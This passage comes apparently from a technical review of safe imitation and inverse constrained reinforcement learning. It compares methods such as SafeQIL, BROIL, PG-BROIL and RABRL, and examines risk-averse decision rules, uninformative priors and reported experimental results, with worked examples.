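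The same set-up also tests whether there are enough demonstrations. The user also specifies a level of reward that the final policy must reach. With too few demonstrations, the constraint is so strict that no policy can reach that level, so the user knows to collect more. This is a practical improvement on a method that returns a constraint from any amount of data without warning that there may be too little.

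The reliability of the stated confidence depends on the network. Its weights start at random, so the designer never specifies a prior for a manoeuvre unlike anything in the data. The count for such a manoeuvre depends on how the trained network generalises. The method also assumes that the experts were optimal and the reward is known, and a stated confidence of 90% does not account for the chance that either assumption is false.

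### Capping the value of unfamiliar states

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) do not use an explicit list of constraints. They object to a common ICRL method that scores a trajectory by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is safe. One doubtful step can bring the product close to zero, and the agent then has no reason to return to safety. Even 50 steps at 0.99 each give a product of only 0.61. They also warn of the opposite failure, in which a large reward draws the agent through states that are about as likely to be unsafe as safe.

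Their algorithm, SafeQIL, works on the Q-values of single steps. It knows the task reward and has safe demonstrations, and it also learns from its own attempts at the task. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent's reward for a step is then, in effect, a mixture:

φ × (task reward) + (1 − φ) × log φ

A step with a task reward of 2 counts as about 0.65 when φ is 0.5 and as −4.5 when φ is 0.01. This uses a pessimistic assumption about unfamiliar states where a Bayesian method would use a prior.

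SafeQIL also puts a ceiling on the Q-values of unfamiliar states. For each state the agent visits, the algorithm looks up the closest demonstrated state and calculates the value of the action that the demonstrator took there. Suppose that value is 10. If the agent's estimate for some action in the unfamiliar state is 14, training pushes it down. An estimate of 6 is left alone. The discriminator controls how strongly the ceiling applies. (The printed formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so it is presumably a slip.)

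Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that unfamiliar states have lower values than demonstrated ones when the safety judgement is a strict yes or no. The proof doesn't carry over to a probability like φ, so the algorithm enforces the ceiling on unfamiliar states' values through training. Because the discriminator evaluates states rather than state-action pairs, the ceiling doesn't apply to dangerous actions in familiar states. The agent can learn to avoid those actions only from the low values of the states they lead to.

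The SafeQIL experiments used four simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with 40 demonstrations per task that a person recorded using a keyboard. The table compares SafeQIL with VICRL, an imitation method called SAC-GAIL, and SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores safety. Each cell gives the mean reward and then the mean safety cost over three training runs. A lower cost is safer.

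| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | SAC | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

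SafeQIL had a lower cost than SAC on every task, and also a lower cost than both tested versions of an older ICRL method. The paper's conclusion that SafeQIL consistently reduces costs compared with VICRL doesn't match its table, where VICRL has the lower mean cost on three of the four tasks. VICRL's lower costs came with much lower rewards on the button and pushing tasks. On the pushing task, the two methods' costs are too close to tell apart, given standard deviations of 30 for SafeQIL and 71 for VICRL.

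Papadopoulos and Vouros also calculate the percentage of cost each method removes for each per cent of SAC's reward it gives up. On mean values, SafeQIL has the best ratio only on the goal task, while VICRL has the best on the circle task and SAC-GAIL on the other two. When they penalise methods whose results vary between runs, SafeQIL also has the best ratio on the button task.

The person had no violations, and none of the learned policies came close to that. The person also earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the tasks.

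On the goal task, removing the algorithm's penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost from 34 to 45. Removing the ceiling on Q-values lowered the cost slightly, to 29, but increased the standard deviation between runs from 2.7 to 14. This suggests that the ceiling makes results more consistent, though that is hard to judge from three runs. It doesn't show that the ceiling makes the agent safer on average.

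When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the demonstration data up to eightfold, almost every method generally got worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's driving style changed between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. If they are right, the remedy is a better model of the demonstrator, because more data of the same kind would add more conflicts.

### Is a separate constraint necessary?

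Learning a constraint is computationally harder than learning a reward. The usual inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) method has to find a cost function, a policy, and a multiplier that weights the cost against the reward, and each depends on the other two. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the multiplier is unnecessary. A cost of 3 with a multiplier of 2 gives the same penalty as a cost of 6 with a multiplier of 1. If the learner can choose costs of any size, it can learn the correctly scaled cost directly and subtract it from the known reward.

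The paper proves that the two problems have the same optimal value whenever multiplying an allowed cost function by any non-negative number gives another allowed one. It also proves that, when rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, an ordinary IRL solution also solves the constraint problem. Many ICRL programs don't meet the scaling condition because they represent the constraint as a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. The paper therefore removes the upper limit and uses training penalties to keep costs mostly positive, and close to zero on the expert's pairs. It reports that this simpler method performed as well as or better than earlier ones on a set of simulated control tasks.

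Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the same question but also consider what happens when the agent moves to a new environment. They agree that building safety into the reward simplifies the problem, but find that this corrected reward may no longer keep the agent safe after the move, and that transferring the constraint itself reduces this risk. They support this with a theoretical analysis and experiments in several environments.

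In the two-route example, crossing the patch saves 2, so any penalty above 2 is enough to keep a reward-maximising agent off it. If the learner settles on a penalty of 5, the agent will cross on another road where crossing saves 8, whereas a ban would still prevent it from crossing.

A fixed penalty also can't reproduce some limits, even in the environment where the learner inferred it. For example, a rule might let an agent cross a patch of ground on at most one trip in ten, perhaps so that the ground can recover. A reward-maximising agent will cross on every trip if the penalty is less than the value of the time saved, and never if it is more. If the two are equal, the agent is indifferent, so the penalty still doesn't enforce the limit.

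*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) claims to prove that IRL cannot guarantee safety. Its method, CoCoRL, has a safety guarantee that doesn't require knowing the demonstrators' rewards. CoCoRL learns a convex set of safe behaviours, so a mixture of safe behaviours also counts as safe. For example, if two drivers each keep their expected harm below a limit, an agent that picks one of their policies at random also stays below it, whatever the drivers were trying to achieve. This makes the agent cautious, because it can only use behaviour within the range that the demonstrators covered.

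Transfer also has some experimental support. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) learned constraints from one agent's behaviour and reported that the same constraints worked for agents with different bodies or rewards.

These results apply to different settings, so they conflict less than they seem to. The equivalence proof covers learning in one environment with one known reward. In that setting, a learned penalty seems to be the better choice because it is easier to train and performs at least as well. For an agent that will face new tasks, the argument for a separate constraint is stronger because the constraint can be reused.

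Reusing inferred constraints helps only with hazards that the demonstrations could reveal. In the village without mud, no predicted route touches mud, so forbidding mud would rule out none of them. Scobee and Sastry's method would therefore never add that constraint, and a Bayesian learner would keep its prior about mud. SafeQIL might steer away from mud, but only if its discriminator classifies the muddy ground as unfamiliar.

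## How does uncertainty become cautious behaviour?

Two agents with the same posterior can take different routes if they use different decision rules. A decision rule turns the range of possible returns from each policy into a single score. In the two-route example, where the short route returns −2 or −12 and the long route returns −4, most rules make the agent switch to the long route while the probability of harm, p, is still well below the risk-neutral threshold of 0.2.

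### Five decision rules

| Decision rule | Score of a policy | Short route at p = 0.03 | Agent goes round when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Average return | −2.3 | p > 0.2 |
| Value at risk (VaR), worst 5% | Return at the edge of the worst 5% of cases | −2 | p > 0.05 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), worst 5% | Average return within the worst 5% of cases | −8 | p > 0.01 |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | Average return, less a penalty for spread | −5.7 | p > 0.009 |
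| Worst case | Lowest return under any possible hypothesis | −12 | p > 0 |

The long route scores −4 under every rule. If p = 0.03, for example, the worst 5% of cases consists of 3% in which the patch is unsafe and 2% in which it is safe, so the CVaR of crossing the patch is (3 × −12 + 2 × −2) / 5 = −8. For any p below 0.05, this CVaR equals −2 − 200p, which is below −4 when p exceeds 0.01.

VaR does not measure how bad the returns are beyond its cutoff. At p = 0.03 the cutoff falls among the safe cases, so the short route would still score −2 even if an unsafe patch meant a return of −1,000. If the return were that low, a CVaR agent would go round once p exceeded about 0.0001.

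Subtracting standard deviations has a different fault because it counts good surprises as risk. Suppose a third route returns −4 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. This route is never worse than the long one, but its mean is −1.6 and its standard deviation is 7.2, so subtracting two standard deviations gives a score of −16 and the agent rejects it. The fault disappears when the posterior is Gaussian, because good and bad surprises are then equally likely. The worst 5% then averages 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, so the two rules nearly agree.

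An agent with a more cautious rule also needs less evidence of danger to avoid the patch. From a prior of 0.01, one demonstration of the long route raises p to 0.08, which is enough to make a CVaR agent take that route, while a risk-neutral agent needs a second demonstration. But CVaR offers little protection when the agent misreads the evidence. If unnoticed roadworks force the demonstrator across the patch, p falls to 0.0004, and only the worst-case rule would then keep the agent off it.

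### Mixing the mean with the CVaR

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user choose a point between the mean and the CVaR. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy π that maximises:

λ × E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ψ(π, R)]

R is a reward function drawn from the prior or the posterior, and ψ(π, R) measures how well policy π does if R is the true reward. In the simplest version, ψ is the expected return. The user sets λ, which is unrelated to the λ in QVIRL, between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent is risk-neutral, and at λ = 0 it considers only the CVaR. In the two-route example at p = 0.03, the short route scores −2.3λ − 8(1 − λ), which exceeds −4 only if λ is above about 0.70.

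BROIL guards against uncertainty about the reward but not against bad luck, because ψ already averages over the randomness of the world. In the earlier example of two mountain ledges, the ledge with falling stones involves only one hypothesis, so its CVaR equals its mean. The other ledge may be rotten, and in all of the worst 5% of cases it is. With λ = 0, BROIL would therefore choose the ledge with falling stones even for ten crossings, although harm is then much more likely there.

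BROIL can find the best policy efficiently because it searches over state-action occupancies. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. Under a given reward function, the return is the sum of u(s, a) × R(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so it is linear in the occupancies. The constraints on the occupancies are also linear, since the total occupancy of each state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it.

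That leaves the CVaR, which has an equivalent form for the worst 5%:

CVaR = the largest value, over all σ, of σ − E[max(0, σ − ψ)] / 0.05

For the short route at p = 0.03, the best σ is −2. The shortfall below σ is 10 in 3% of cases, or 0.3 on average, which gives −2 − 0.3 / 0.05 = −8 as before. Replacing each max(0, σ − ψ) with an extra variable that must be at least 0 and at least σ − ψ turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state gives the probability of each action. Optimising VaR, by contrast, is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently.

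Brown and colleagues solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop, once they had samples of the reward function. But rare dangers may be missing from those samples. With 2,000 samples and a cut-off at the worst 1%, the CVaR is an average over 20 reward functions. A hazard with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from 2,000 independent samples, and BROIL cannot hedge against a hazard that is missing from all its samples.

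### Caution from a prior alone

In the first BROIL experiment, the agent has a prior over rewards and no demonstrations. It manages a factory with many machines, whose parts are expensive to replace. Each machine ages through four states, and in each state the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Under the prior, the cost of replacing a part follows a normal distribution, and the cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low mean and a long tail of high costs that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior and calculated the CVaR over the worst 1%.

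With λ = 1, the agent never repairs a machine, because doing nothing gives a higher average return. With λ = 0, it always repairs in the oldest state and sometimes repairs in the second and third. Values in between give intermediate policies, and Brown and colleagues report that giving up a little average return greatly reduced the worst losses. The prior is the same for every λ, so only the decision rule accounts for the differences in behaviour.

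Repairing only some of the time can be a hedge. Suppose there are two short routes, each with an independent 3% chance of being unsafe. Always taking the same one gives a CVaR of −8 over the worst 5% of cases. Choosing between them by a coin toss raises this to about −7.1, because the two routes are rarely both unsafe. Any single trip still has a 3% chance of meeting unsafe ground, so the hedge works only for an agent that spreads its choices over many trips or many machines.

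### Caution relative to the demonstrator

The second experiment reverses the set-up, with one demonstration and no prior knowledge about the reward. A grid has red and white cells of unknown cost and an exit in the bottom-right corner. The demonstration suggests that white is better than red and that leaving is good, but it doesn't show how much worse red is or cover the top-right part of the grid. From there, the shortest route to the exit crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues used Bayesian IRL with β = 10 to draw 2,000 reward functions from the posterior, and calculated the CVaR over the worst 5%.

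The risk-neutral policy takes the shortcut through the red cells. With λ = 0 and the expected return as ψ, the agent still crosses one red cell. Brown and colleagues then set ψ to the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function. With this relative measure and λ = 0, the agent avoids red cells completely, and it takes the shortcut more readily as λ increases.

This is because some reward functions in the posterior give white cells a large penalty and red cells one only slightly larger, so under them a long detour over white is one of the worst things the agent could do. In an invented example with two hypotheses, the shortcut crosses one red cell and two white ones, and the detour crosses six white cells, as did the demonstrator.

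| | White −0.6, red −0.8 | White −0.1, red −1 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, total return | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Detour, total return | −3.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| Shortcut, relative to demonstrator | +1.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Detour, relative to demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each hypothesis has a probability of at least 5%, the last column is also the CVaR at the worst 5%. A risk-averse agent takes the shortcut if it evaluates its total return, but takes the detour if it evaluates its return relative to the demonstrator's. Risk aversion alone therefore doesn't make an agent stay with what it has seen people do.

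The relative measure makes the agent more cautious on unfamiliar ground than on ground the demonstrator used. If the demonstrator never touched mud, the demonstrator's return doesn't depend on the penalty for mud, so subtracting that return leaves all the uncertainty about mud in place. Penalties that the demonstrator also incurred largely cancel out. This works well when the demonstrator's usual ground is safe, but it also makes the agent less cautious about any harm the demonstrator was already causing.

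Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with two earlier methods. Maximum entropy IRL, which is risk-neutral, sometimes took shortcuts through red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL, a worst-case method, always avoided red cells but often took a long time to leave, because its objective was to match the time the demonstrator spent on each kind of cell. Both BROIL versions did better across the posterior samples, but their policies had been optimised on that same posterior, so the comparison gives little evidence of how BROIL would perform if the posterior were wrong. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour.

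### Continuous movement and unknown physics

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, which a robot arm doesn't have. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced it with PG-BROIL, a policy gradient method that improves a policy through many small adjustments. The agent tries its current policy, scores the results under every sampled reward function, and gives extra weight in the next adjustment to the reward functions under which it did worst. With λ = 0.5 and a cut-off at the worst 5%, each of those reward functions counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside that 5%.

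One test used a prior and no demonstrations. A simulated robot had to reach a goal, and a gray region lay on the direct route. Entering the region had an uncertain effect on the reward:

| Effect on reward | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average is +5, so a risk-neutral robot should go through. (The printed formula reverses the sign of this effect, but the accompanying text and the results fit the version given here.) At high values of λ the robot drove straight across the region, at 0.45 it avoided part of it, and at low values it drove around almost all of it. Setting λ to 0 made training unstable, and the resulting policy was worse even for a cautious user, with a lower average return and a lower CVaR than the policy trained with λ = 0.2.

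Javed and colleagues also gave a simulated robot arm five pairs of ranked demonstrations. In these, the arm never entered a certain region of the tabletop, and its target was never near that region. In the test, the target moved and the region sometimes lay in the way. The posterior put a high probability on reaching the target being good, but the reward weight for the region could be anywhere from −1 to +1. The table gives the average number of steps per 200-step episode for three methods that all learned from the rankings.

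| Method | Reward used for planning | Steps in unknown region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRL | Single most likely | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | Posterior mean | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | Mean and CVaR (λ = 0.15, worst 10%) | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Bayesian REX and PG-BROIL learn the reward in the same way, so the decision rule probably explains most of the difference between them. The mean and the most likely reward functions both gave the unknown region a small bonus, although no demonstration had entered it. With no evidence and a symmetric prior, the mean should be close to zero, so the bonus was probably due to chance in the sampling. A planner that uses only the mean will still act on that bonus. The results varied widely (the standard deviation for Bayesian REX in the region was 35 steps) and came from only three training runs.

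Caution sometimes also improved performance. In another task, a robot had to pick up litter and stay out of a gray border, and it learned from three ranked pairs of demonstrations. In the better demonstrations the robot also spent more time on white ground, so Bayesian REX inferred about as high a reward for being on white ground as for collecting litter. The robot trained with it picked up 1.6 pieces per episode on average. PG-BROIL accounted for hypotheses in which white ground had zero or negative reward, and the robot trained with it collected 8.4 pieces and spent less time in the border. Javed and colleagues reported this result for the best value of λ they tried, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose λ that way.

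### The price of caution

Bajgar and colleagues use mean minus two standard deviations in a small example. The learner knows the reward of every tile in a grid almost exactly, except for one, whose prior is Gaussian with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which is consistent with the best route from the bottom-right corner going either through that tile or round it. An agent in that corner that plans with the posterior mean values going through at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it goes through. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the reward, the value of going through drops to 2.7 and the agent goes round.

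The number of standard deviations subtracted matters as much as the rule itself. Each one lowers the value of going through by about 2.65, so an agent that subtracted only one would still cross the tile. Subtracting two lowers the value by 5.3. Under the prior alone, two standard deviations would total 20, or 16 after one step of discounting. The smaller drop suggests that the demonstration had already narrowed the agent's belief about the tile considerably.

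Bajgar and colleagues also measured how much caution reduces return, using the 100 random grids on which they compared QVIRL, AVRIL and ValueWalk. For each method's posterior over state rewards, they computed one policy that maximised the mean return and another that maximised the CVaR over the worst 10%. On the scale below, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior to score every policy.

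| Source of posterior | Policy maximises | True return | Mean over posterior | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk's accurate posterior, caution lowered the average return over the posterior by about four points and made no clear difference to the true return. With QVIRL the drop was 17 points and the worst 10% of returns hardly improved, which Bajgar and colleagues attribute to a less accurate estimate of the tails. A posterior can therefore be accurate enough for planning with the mean but not for planning with CVaR. AVRIL gained most from caution, though even its cautious policy did much worse than those of the other methods.

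The policy that was truly best in each grid scored only −4.1 over the worst 10% of the posterior. It went through some states because they were good, but no demonstration had visited them, so the learner could not know that. A cautious agent avoids good unvisited states like these as well as dangerous ones.

### Is worst-case planning too timid?

Many earlier methods planned for the worst reward function that fitted the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues object that this leads to absurd caution. A household robot would never cross an unfamiliar patch of red flooring in case it was lava, and a driverless car might never join a busy motorway. Refusing to act is arguably acceptable when mistakes are irreversible, but it has drawbacks too, and the longer way round may itself be the dangerous choice, as in the red-and-white grid.

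An agent can be cautious without assuming the worst. In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Brown and Niekum (2017) started from a uniform prior over reward weights and updated it with demonstrations. For each sampled reward function, they calculated how much return a policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward. The value at risk (VaR) of this loss gives a limit that the true loss should rarely exceed. On 200 random grids, the limit was usually correct and much tighter than a worst-case bound, which doesn't account for how improbable the worst reward function is. In a small grid with red and white cells, a policy chosen to minimise this VaR avoided red entirely, while the policy for the most likely reward was less careful.

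The limit is reliable only if the model of the demonstrator is reasonable. Brown and Niekum tested demonstrations in which 20% of the actions were random. When they set the reliability parameter (β in the earlier formula) to 50, the VaR often fell below the true loss. Values between 1 and 10 gave accurate limits.

Planning with CVaR also becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) put a Dirichlet prior on the transition probabilities, with every count set to 1, and updated it from observed transitions instead of demonstrations. They prove that planning with CVaR over the posterior tends to underestimate a policy's value, and that the underestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Four times as much data halves the underestimate, and moving the cut-off from the worst 50% to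 the worst 5% makes it about 2.6 times as large.

This reply to the objection that the agent is too timid is convincing for familiar terrain, but the proof assumes that the agent keeps collecting data on the actions its policy takes. An agent that always goes around the patch never collects data on crossing it, so it may never become less cautious about the patch.

Without data, planning with CVaR can be as cautious as planning for the worst case. If the prior gives a terrain weight equal chances of being −2, −1, 0 or 1, the values that Ellis and colleagues allowed, the worst value has a probability of 25%. The CVaR at the worst 5% is therefore −2, the same value a worst-case planner would assume. A uniform prior between −1 and 1 gives −0.95, close to its worst value of −1. On unseen terrain, CVaR is clearly less cautious than worst-case planning only if the prior makes severe harm improbable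 or the user averages over a larger share of the outcomes.

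## What does the agent do when the prior is uninformative?

A designer who knows nothing about the hazards may want a prior that favours no hypothesis, and the usual choice is to give every hypothesis the same probability. The designer still has to decide what counts as a hypothesis, and depending on that decision, the agent may start out almost certain that an unfamiliar route is unsafe or may give it even odds of being safe.

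### Uniform over what?

Scobee and Sastry use a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to every candidate set of forbidden state-action pairs. If every possible set is a candidate, each pair is independently forbidden with probability 0.5, so a route of ten unseen steps is wholly safe with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A designer who chooses this prior to express ignorance is in effect assuming that close to half of all pairs are forbidden. With 100 unseen pairs, the chance that 30 or fewer are forbidden is about 1 in 25,000.

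Other priors could equally be called uninformative. The designer could put a uniform prior on the share of forbidden pairs, so that 5% is as likely as 50%. Or the designer could treat the ten steps as a single terrain, with a 50% chance that all of it is forbidden. The table gives the probability that all ten steps are safe, before any evidence and after the agent learns that ten other steps on the same terrain are allowed.

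| What the prior makes uniform | No evidence | Ten other steps are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The set of forbidden pairs | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The share of pairs that are forbidden | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Whether the terrain is forbidden | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The separate coin tosses don't link the steps, so the evidence has no effect, while a shared terrain links them completely.

Adding more kinds of constraint can make a uniform prior more pessimistic. Scobee and Sastry allow constraints on states, actions and features. If a designer gives each constraint an independent probability of 0.5, a state-action pair with one feature, such as its terrain, has a 0.125 probability of being allowed, because its state, action and feature must all be allowed.

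Priors on transition probabilities have the same problem. Mitta and colleagues describe a Dirichlet prior as "completely uninformative" when every count is 1. Suppose an action could take a robot to any of nine cells, three of which are water. With a count of 1 for each cell, the robot starts with a one-in-three probability of getting wet. If the designer had listed only two outcomes, wet and dry, the same rule would give one in two. After nine dry moves, the nine-cell estimate falls to 0.17 and the two-outcome estimate falls to 0.09, so the prior that was more pessimistic at first is now more optimistic. The two-outcome estimate fell faster because its prior is equivalent to only two imaginary observations instead of nine.

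### The middle of the range

*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats Ramachandran and Amir's suggestion of a uniform prior over rewards when the designer knows only their range, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) assumes a uniform prior. The mean of this prior is 0 if the range is −1 to 1, but −4.5 if the range is −10 to 1. A risk-neutral agent plans with this mean for states it hasn't seen, so the designer's choice of range determines how attractive those states are to the agent.

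The agent's choice also depends on the scale on which the prior is uniform. Suppose the penalty for crossing a patch lies somewhere between 1 and 100. If the prior is uniform over the penalty, the expected penalty is 50.5. If it is uniform over the logarithm of the penalty, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100, the expected penalty is 21.5. If going around the patch carries a penalty of 30, the agent will go around under the first prior and cross under the second.

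Villin and Dimitrakakis centre their reward prior on zero. They argue that for states with little information, this is generally safer than assuming an incentive to go there. Whether zero is cautious depends on the rewards of familiar states. In their randomly generated games, every true reward was 0 or 1, so zero was the lowest possible expected reward. In a driving task where every familiar terrain has a small negative reward, an agent that gave unseen terrain a weight of zero would prefer it to any familiar terrain.

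### Uniform rewards and uneven behaviour

A prior that is uniform over rewards can still favour some behaviours over others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider the uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1. Under this prior, the probability that a perfect demonstrator would follow a given deterministic policy is the share of reward functions that make that policy optimal. They prove that this share can differ between policies, and they prove a similar result for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators.

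In an invented example, a driver at a fork can either stop or drive on to a junction with two exits. The prior gives the four actions (stopping, driving on and taking either exit) independent rewards, each uniform between −1 and 1, and there is no discounting. Driving on is the better choice with probability 0.64, because the driver can then pick the better exit. With ten exits, the probability rises to 0.82. Under this prior, demonstrators are therefore expected to go where there are more options, although the designer never expressed a view about that.

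Lazzati and Metelli correct the imbalance by limiting the values of states and actions instead of the rewards. Within suitable limits, every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of reward functions. They point out that this balance may not hold in a different environment. That makes the prior less useful for safety, since the agent depends on it most where it has no demonstrations.

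Their method then plans with the average of all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations. If the demonstrator is perfectly rational, this average can be rescaled so that the demonstrated action in a visited state gets a reward of 1 and every other action there gets 0. In a state that is missing from the data, each action gets 1/A, where A is the number of actions. With five actions this is 0.2, which is more than the agent gets for departing from the demonstrations in a visited state but less than it gets for following them.

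The versions for imperfect demonstrators penalize unseen states much more heavily. They base the reward on the logarithm of how often the demonstrator took each action, with a floor on the frequency to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Every action in an unseen state gets the floor frequency. If the floor is 0.01, its logarithm is −4.6, the same as for an action that the demonstrator never took in a state it visited. The theorems behind these two versions assume that the demonstrator visits every state, so the low value for unseen states is a default in the algorithm and doesn't follow from the balanced prior.

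### The village with mud

Ellis and colleagues tested their method, risk averse Bayesian reward learning (RABRL), with an uninformative prior over the 64 candidate reward functions. RABRL updates this prior using the mud-free drives described earlier, with the demonstrator's reliability β set to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiments compared two versions of RABRL with a third model that used maximum entropy IRL, which has no explicit prior. One version of RABRL has a uniform prior over 60 reward functions. It excludes the four that give all three terrains the same weight, because any behaviour looks optimal under them. The other version has a Dirichlet prior, which lets the designer include a known preference among terrains. This version first converts each set of weights into positive numbers that add up to 1, which removes any constant added to all of them. The weights (−2, −1, 0)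 and (−1, 0, 1) therefore get the same prior probability, so a designer can express that mud is worse than grass but not that mud is harmful in itself.

After the update, RABRL chooses one weight for each terrain, so that the robot can plan with a single reward function. Ellis and colleagues prefer this to planning with many reward functions because it takes less computation and is easier to trace. The choice depends on the normalised entropy of the belief about that weight:

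H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k) / log₂ 4

Here p(k) is the posterior probability of weight k, and the sum runs over the four possible weights. The entropy H is 0 when one weight has all the probability, and 1 when all four are equally likely. If H is at least 1 − ε, the terrain gets the lowest possible weight, −2. Otherwise it gets its posterior mean. With a larger ε, the robot assigns −2 at lower levels of uncertainty. Ellis and colleagues set ε to 0.01, so the rule for uncertain terrain applied only when H was 0.99 or more.

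| Model | Entropy: grass | Entropy: mud | Entropy: asphalt | Weight: grass | Weight: mud | Weight: asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RABRL, uniform prior | 0.974 | 0.981 | about 0 | −0.258 | −0.687 | 1.000 |
| RABRL, Dirichlet prior | 0.759 | 0.797 | about 0 | −0.687 | −1.253 | 1.000 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | – | – | – | −0.304 | 0.000 | 0.567 |

The simulated robot then drove through three test scenarios with mud. In each scenario it made five runs per model, always from the same start to the same goal. It had mapped the area in advance and used the simulator's correct terrain labels, so it never mistook mud for something else. The next table gives the average share of time it spent in mud and the average path length.

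| Model | Mud, scenario 1 | Mud, scenario 2 | Mud, scenario 3 | Length, scenario 1 | Length, scenario 2 | Length, scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RABRL, uniform prior | 0.209 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 335.8 | 436.0 | 454.6 |
| RABRL, Dirichlet prior | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 343.4 | 431.0 | 492.6 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.312 | 0.172 | 0.899 | 327.0 | 267.2 | 465.0 |

Both versions of RABRL kept the robot out of the mud completely in two scenarios. In scenario 2, this made the route more than 60% longer. In scenario 3, the robot with the uniform prior avoided the mud and still took a slightly shorter route than the maximum entropy robot, which spent 90% of its time in mud.

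Ellis and colleagues report that the Dirichlet version and maximum entropy IRL differed significantly in time spent in mud in all three scenarios (p < 0.001), but in path length only in scenario 2. Each test compares repeated runs of one route, so a low p-value means that the result was repeatable on that route, but it is little evidence that the result would hold in other villages.

### Why the robot avoided the mud

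Ellis and colleagues attribute the low weights for mud to high uncertainty, but their published figures suggest a different explanation. The analysis that follows is not in their paper.

The highest entropy in the table is 0.981 and the threshold was 0.99, so the rule for uncertain terrain never applied, and every weight RABRL produced is a posterior mean. For mud, the uniform version's mean of −0.687 is close to −0.5, the average of the possible weights −2, −1, 0 and 1. The demonstrations had raised asphalt's weight to the maximum of 1, while mud's weight stayed near the middle of the range, so the robot preferred asphalt.

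The gap between −0.5 and −0.687 seems to come from the excluded reward functions. The posterior put all its probability on a weight of 1 for asphalt, and the prior excludes reward functions in which all three weights are 1, so a weight of 1 for mud became less likely. If the drives contained no other information about mud, a mean of −0.687 implies a probability of about 0.16 for a weight of 1 and 0.28 for each of the other weights. The entropy of this distribution is 0.981, which exactly matches the reported value.

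Without that exclusion, the four weights for mud would have stayed equally likely. The entropy would have been 1, and the rule would have given mud a weight of −2. So whether the robot treated mud as uncertain depended on the exclusion of four of the 64 reward functions, for a reason unrelated to mud.

Ellis and colleagues must have divided the entropy by log₂ 4, as in the version above, because only that divisor fits their reported values. Their printed formula divides by log₂ 64, for the 64 reward functions. With that formula, a belief over four weights could never have an entropy above 0.33, so it could not reach the threshold of 0.99.

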